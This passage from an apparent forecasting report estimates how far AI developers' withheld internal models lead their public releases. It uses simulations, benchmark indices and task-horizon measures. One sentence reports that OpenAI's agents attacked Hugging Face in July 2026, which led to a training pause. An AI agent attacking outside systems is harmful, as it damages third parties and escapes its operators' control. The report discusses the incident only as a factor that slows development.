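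Past forecasts are another reason to keep the growth range wide. Zvi recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI research to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's own team did not expect much acceleration. METR's central estimate of the speedup at Anthropic turned out to be about 2 times.

### What the calculation leaves out

The lag and the growth rate may not be independent. A company that makes an unusually large advance may hold the model back longer because it is dangerous, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Long lags would then coincide with fast growth, and the largest gaps would be larger than in the simple calculation. With a correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of the lag and the growth rate, the 90% range for the example widens to 0.19 to 3.0 doublings.

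Safety problems can also slow development and release together. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back some larger reinforcement learning runs until it had stricter security requirements. It restarted one of those runs on 28 August. Such pauses link long lags to slow growth, and a correlation of −0.5 between lag and growth narrows the range to 0.29–1.95 doublings. There are too few dated cases to tell which effect is stronger.

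The calculation also treats progress as smooth, although new models arrive in steps. A lognormal distribution can't produce a gap of exactly zero, and it gives little weight to the possibility that a developer has withheld a model for a year. If the range of lags comes only from released models, it leaves out the withheld ones.

Error in the capability measure adds separate uncertainty, which matters most when someone checks the estimate against a published score. In Epoch AI's May 2026 data, the interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 155.8 to 167.5 and the interval for the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 from 148.4 to 159.3. Each is 11 or 12 points wide, more than the average gap of 8 points between the best open and closed models. Differences between models are more certain than individual scores because many errors affect all scores alike, and Epoch AI's interval for that average gap was only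 4 points wide. But a single index score for an internal model would still not show its lead to within a point or two.

### A simulation with three states

A simulation can include zero gaps and withheld models by picking one of three situations at random. This version uses the doubling time and lag from the example and adds invented probabilities.

1. Draw a doubling time from a lognormal distribution with a median of 4 months and a 90% range of 2.5 to 6.4. In a spreadsheet, this is 4 × e^(0.29z), where z is a random number from a standard bell curve.
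2. Choose a state: "nothing new inside" with a probability of 20%, "one model ahead" with 60%, or "a long-withheld model" with 20%.
3. Set the time gap. It is zero if there is nothing new inside. If the company is one model ahead, draw from a distribution with a median of 3 months and a 90% range of 1 to 9. For a long-withheld model, use a median of 8 months and a range of 4 to 16.
4. Divide the time gap by the doubling time to get the number of doublings.
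5. Repeat the first four steps 100,000 times and sort the results. The middle value is the median, and the values 5% from each end give the 90% range.

The median is about 0.74 doublings, almost the same as before, but the range is now zero to 3.2 doublings. At the upper end, the internal horizon is about nine times the public one, compared with 5.6 times in the simple calculation. Withheld models appear in a fifth of the draws but contribute 44% of the average number of doublings.

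The estimate therefore depends heavily on the probabilities in step 2. If the chance of a long-withheld model rises to 40% and the chance of being one model ahead falls to 40%, the median rises to 1.0 doublings and the upper end to 3.7. The simulation can account for correlation between the doubling time and the time gap by drawing linked values of z for them. It can also predict a measured score by adding a random test error after step 4.

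The probabilities should also change with the date. A developer that has just released its best model is less likely to have a newer one inside, so "nothing new inside" should get a higher probability soon after several flagship releases than at the end of a quiet period. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a Hindi news article, counts 12 major models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November 2026, out of 44 for the year. Many were smaller or cheaper models that did not advance the frontier, so the count alone can't give a probability.

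### An estimate for 1 December 2026

The estimate below is this report's own calculation. Its ranges are judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections, not statistical confidence intervals.

Three American companies released flagship models in November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came out on the 9th, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the 10th and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th. None of the three is best at everything. In Anthropic's own results, Gemini 4 Carbon beats Fable 5.2 on AutomationBench by 53.9% to 51.4%. OpenAI claims GPT-6.2 Astra outperforms the strongest Fable model on a test of multistep professional work, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The estimate uses Fable 5.2 as the public frontier because Willison found it slightly ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra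 on various benchmarks. Fable 5.2 had been public for 22 days on 1 December.

The delay here is the time since the internal frontier first reached Fable 5.2's level. Anthropic has not published when it first used the model internally, but two clues limit the date. The engineer's demonstration suggests at least eight days of internal use before release. TecAdmin lists the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends, as June 2026, so the model could not have existed before 1 June, 161 days before release. Adding the 22 days since release gives a delay of between one and six months.

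These limits apply only to Fable 5.2, and another company could have reached the same level earlier. The estimate uses a median of 3 months and a 90% range of 1.5 to 6 months. The lower end is close to the 42 days for Mythos Preview, the median is a little less than the 105 days to the release of Fable 5, and the upper end matches the six months for GPT-4.

| Input | Central value | 90% range | Basis |
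|---|---|---|---|
| Delay up to 1 December | 3 months | 1.5 to 6 months | Limits for Fable 5.2, with Mythos Preview and GPT-4 as checks |
| Index growth | 19 points a year | 13 to 28 | Earlier growth of 13.6 points, multiplied by METR's speed-up of 1.4 for all developers |
| Horizon doubling time | 4 months | 2.5 to 6.4 | METR's results and later estimates |
| Growth in effective compute | 30 times a year | 8 to 250 | Compute growing 5 times a year and efficiency 6 times, with a range of 1.6 to 50 for efficiency |

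With the lognormal method, these inputs give the following estimates.

| Unit | Central gap | 90% range | Share of variance from the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.8 points | 2.2 to 10.5 points | 77% |
| Task horizon | 1.7 times (0.75 doublings) | 1.3 to 3.3 times | 69% |
| Effective compute | 2.3 times | 1.4 to 7.3 times | 67% |

The delay is still the largest source of uncertainty in every unit, although its range is narrower than in the first example. Treating GPT-6.2 Astra as the public frontier and shortening the delay by the eight days between the two releases would reduce the index gap by only 0.4 points. A delay of 1.5 months would halve the gap to 2.4 points, and a delay of six months would double it to 9.5.

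The growth rate for the index is also open to dispute. The gap would be 3.5 points at Epoch AI's public rate of 14 points a year, and 6.5 points at METR's rate for Anthropic of about 26 points a year. In a comment posted after METR's report in the running forum thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each roughly doubled their pace once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. Anthropic has since caught up and now sets the pace for the industry. On this account, Anthropic's rate fairly describes the current frontier, but it may come from a delayed benefit of reinforcement learning and is no reason to expect further acceleration.

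The ranges in the table also assume that some internal model is better than Fable 5.2. If there is even a 10% chance that none is, the lower end of each 90% range falls to zero.

### Counting the latest withheld models

The three unreleased models that METR examined at Anthropic provide a test of the assumed delay. The delay depends on which of them first reached the level of Fable 5.2. For each model, the table shows the delay from the end of training (as dated by The Indian Express) to 1 December, and it uses the central growth rates.

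| First model to reach Fable 5.2's level | Delay | Index gap | Horizon ratio | Effective compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 4 | 1 to 3 months | 1.6 to 4.8 points | 1.2 to 1.7 | 1.3 to 2.3 |
| Model 3 | 2 to 4 months | 3.2 to 6.3 points | 1.4 to 2.0 | 1.8 to 3.1 |
| Model 2 | 4 to 5 months | 6.3 to 7.9 points | 2.0 to 2.4 | 3.1 to 4.1 |

Model 2 is the least likely of the three to still add to the hidden capability gap. It was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, and Fable 5.2, which is two updates later than the public version of Mythos 5, has probably overtaken it.

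Model 4 is harder to identify. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a set of forum comments on METR's chart, assumes that it belongs to the Mythos class because of its timing and high score. Fable 5.2 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2 and came out four days after METR published its report, so Model 4 may be an early version of Fable 5.2. If so, it should not be counted as a second hidden advance. If it is a separate and stronger model, Anthropic had already passed the level of Fable 5.2 by October, and the delay is probably in the upper half of the first row's range or in the second row's range.

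dprkay also notes that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates on the chart as two public models, and score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. At 29 points a year, that is about three weeks of progress. dprkay takes the shared dates to mean that the internal and public versions are different checkpoints of the same pretrained model. If that is right, the public gets a slightly weaker version as well as a later one, and the difference would come on top of the delay. Adding 1.6 points to the central index estimate would raise it to 6.4.

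OpenAI also has an unreleased successor to GPT-6.2 Astra, which makes a gap of zero less likely but doesn't improve the estimate of the gap's size. Cotra and Denain plotted its log-perplexity separately and left it out of their trend lines, and OpenAI's measurements can't be compared directly with Anthropic's. The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra probably no longer counts toward the gap, since the public can now use the version that followed it.

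### Why the three units need not agree

All three estimates use the same delay, so an error in the delay moves them in the same direction. Their growth rates come from different data, so an error in one doesn't necessarily affect the others.

Part of the difference is that only the index rate includes the 1.4-times speed-up that METR measured on an index. If the same speed-up applied to the other two rates, the horizon ratio would rise from 1.7 to 2.1 and the effective compute ratio from 2.3 to 3.3. It is unclear whether the speed-up should apply. The four-month doubling time already reflects some models from 2026. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic, so in effective compute the speed-up would have to appear as better efficiency, the part that outsiders measure least well.

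As a rule of thumb, five index points equal one doubling of the 80% horizon. The estimated gap of 4.8 points with the speed-up therefore corresponds to a horizon ratio of 1.9, while the gap of 3.5 points without it corresponds to 1.6, close to the direct estimate of 1.7.

Other differences would remain even with perfect data, because models do not improve equally at everything. Epoch AI found that three measures of capability sped up in 2024, but a fourth, based on a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2, followed a single straight line. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on these conditions. A company whose latest model had benefited mainly from reinforcement learning could therefore be well ahead on the general index but barely ahead on WeirdML.

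A model could fall behind on pretraining loss while keeping up on the index, or the reverse, depending on which stage of training its developer had improved. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and pointed out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. At OpenAI's rate since February, three months of progress would lower log-perplexity by 0.039, about half the fall between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. At the earlier rate, three months would lower it by less than 0.006.

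The index and the task horizon agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because both rely heavily on tasks that software can check, and developers train their models on similar tasks. If that training raises test scores more than ability in ordinary work, both will overstate the gap.
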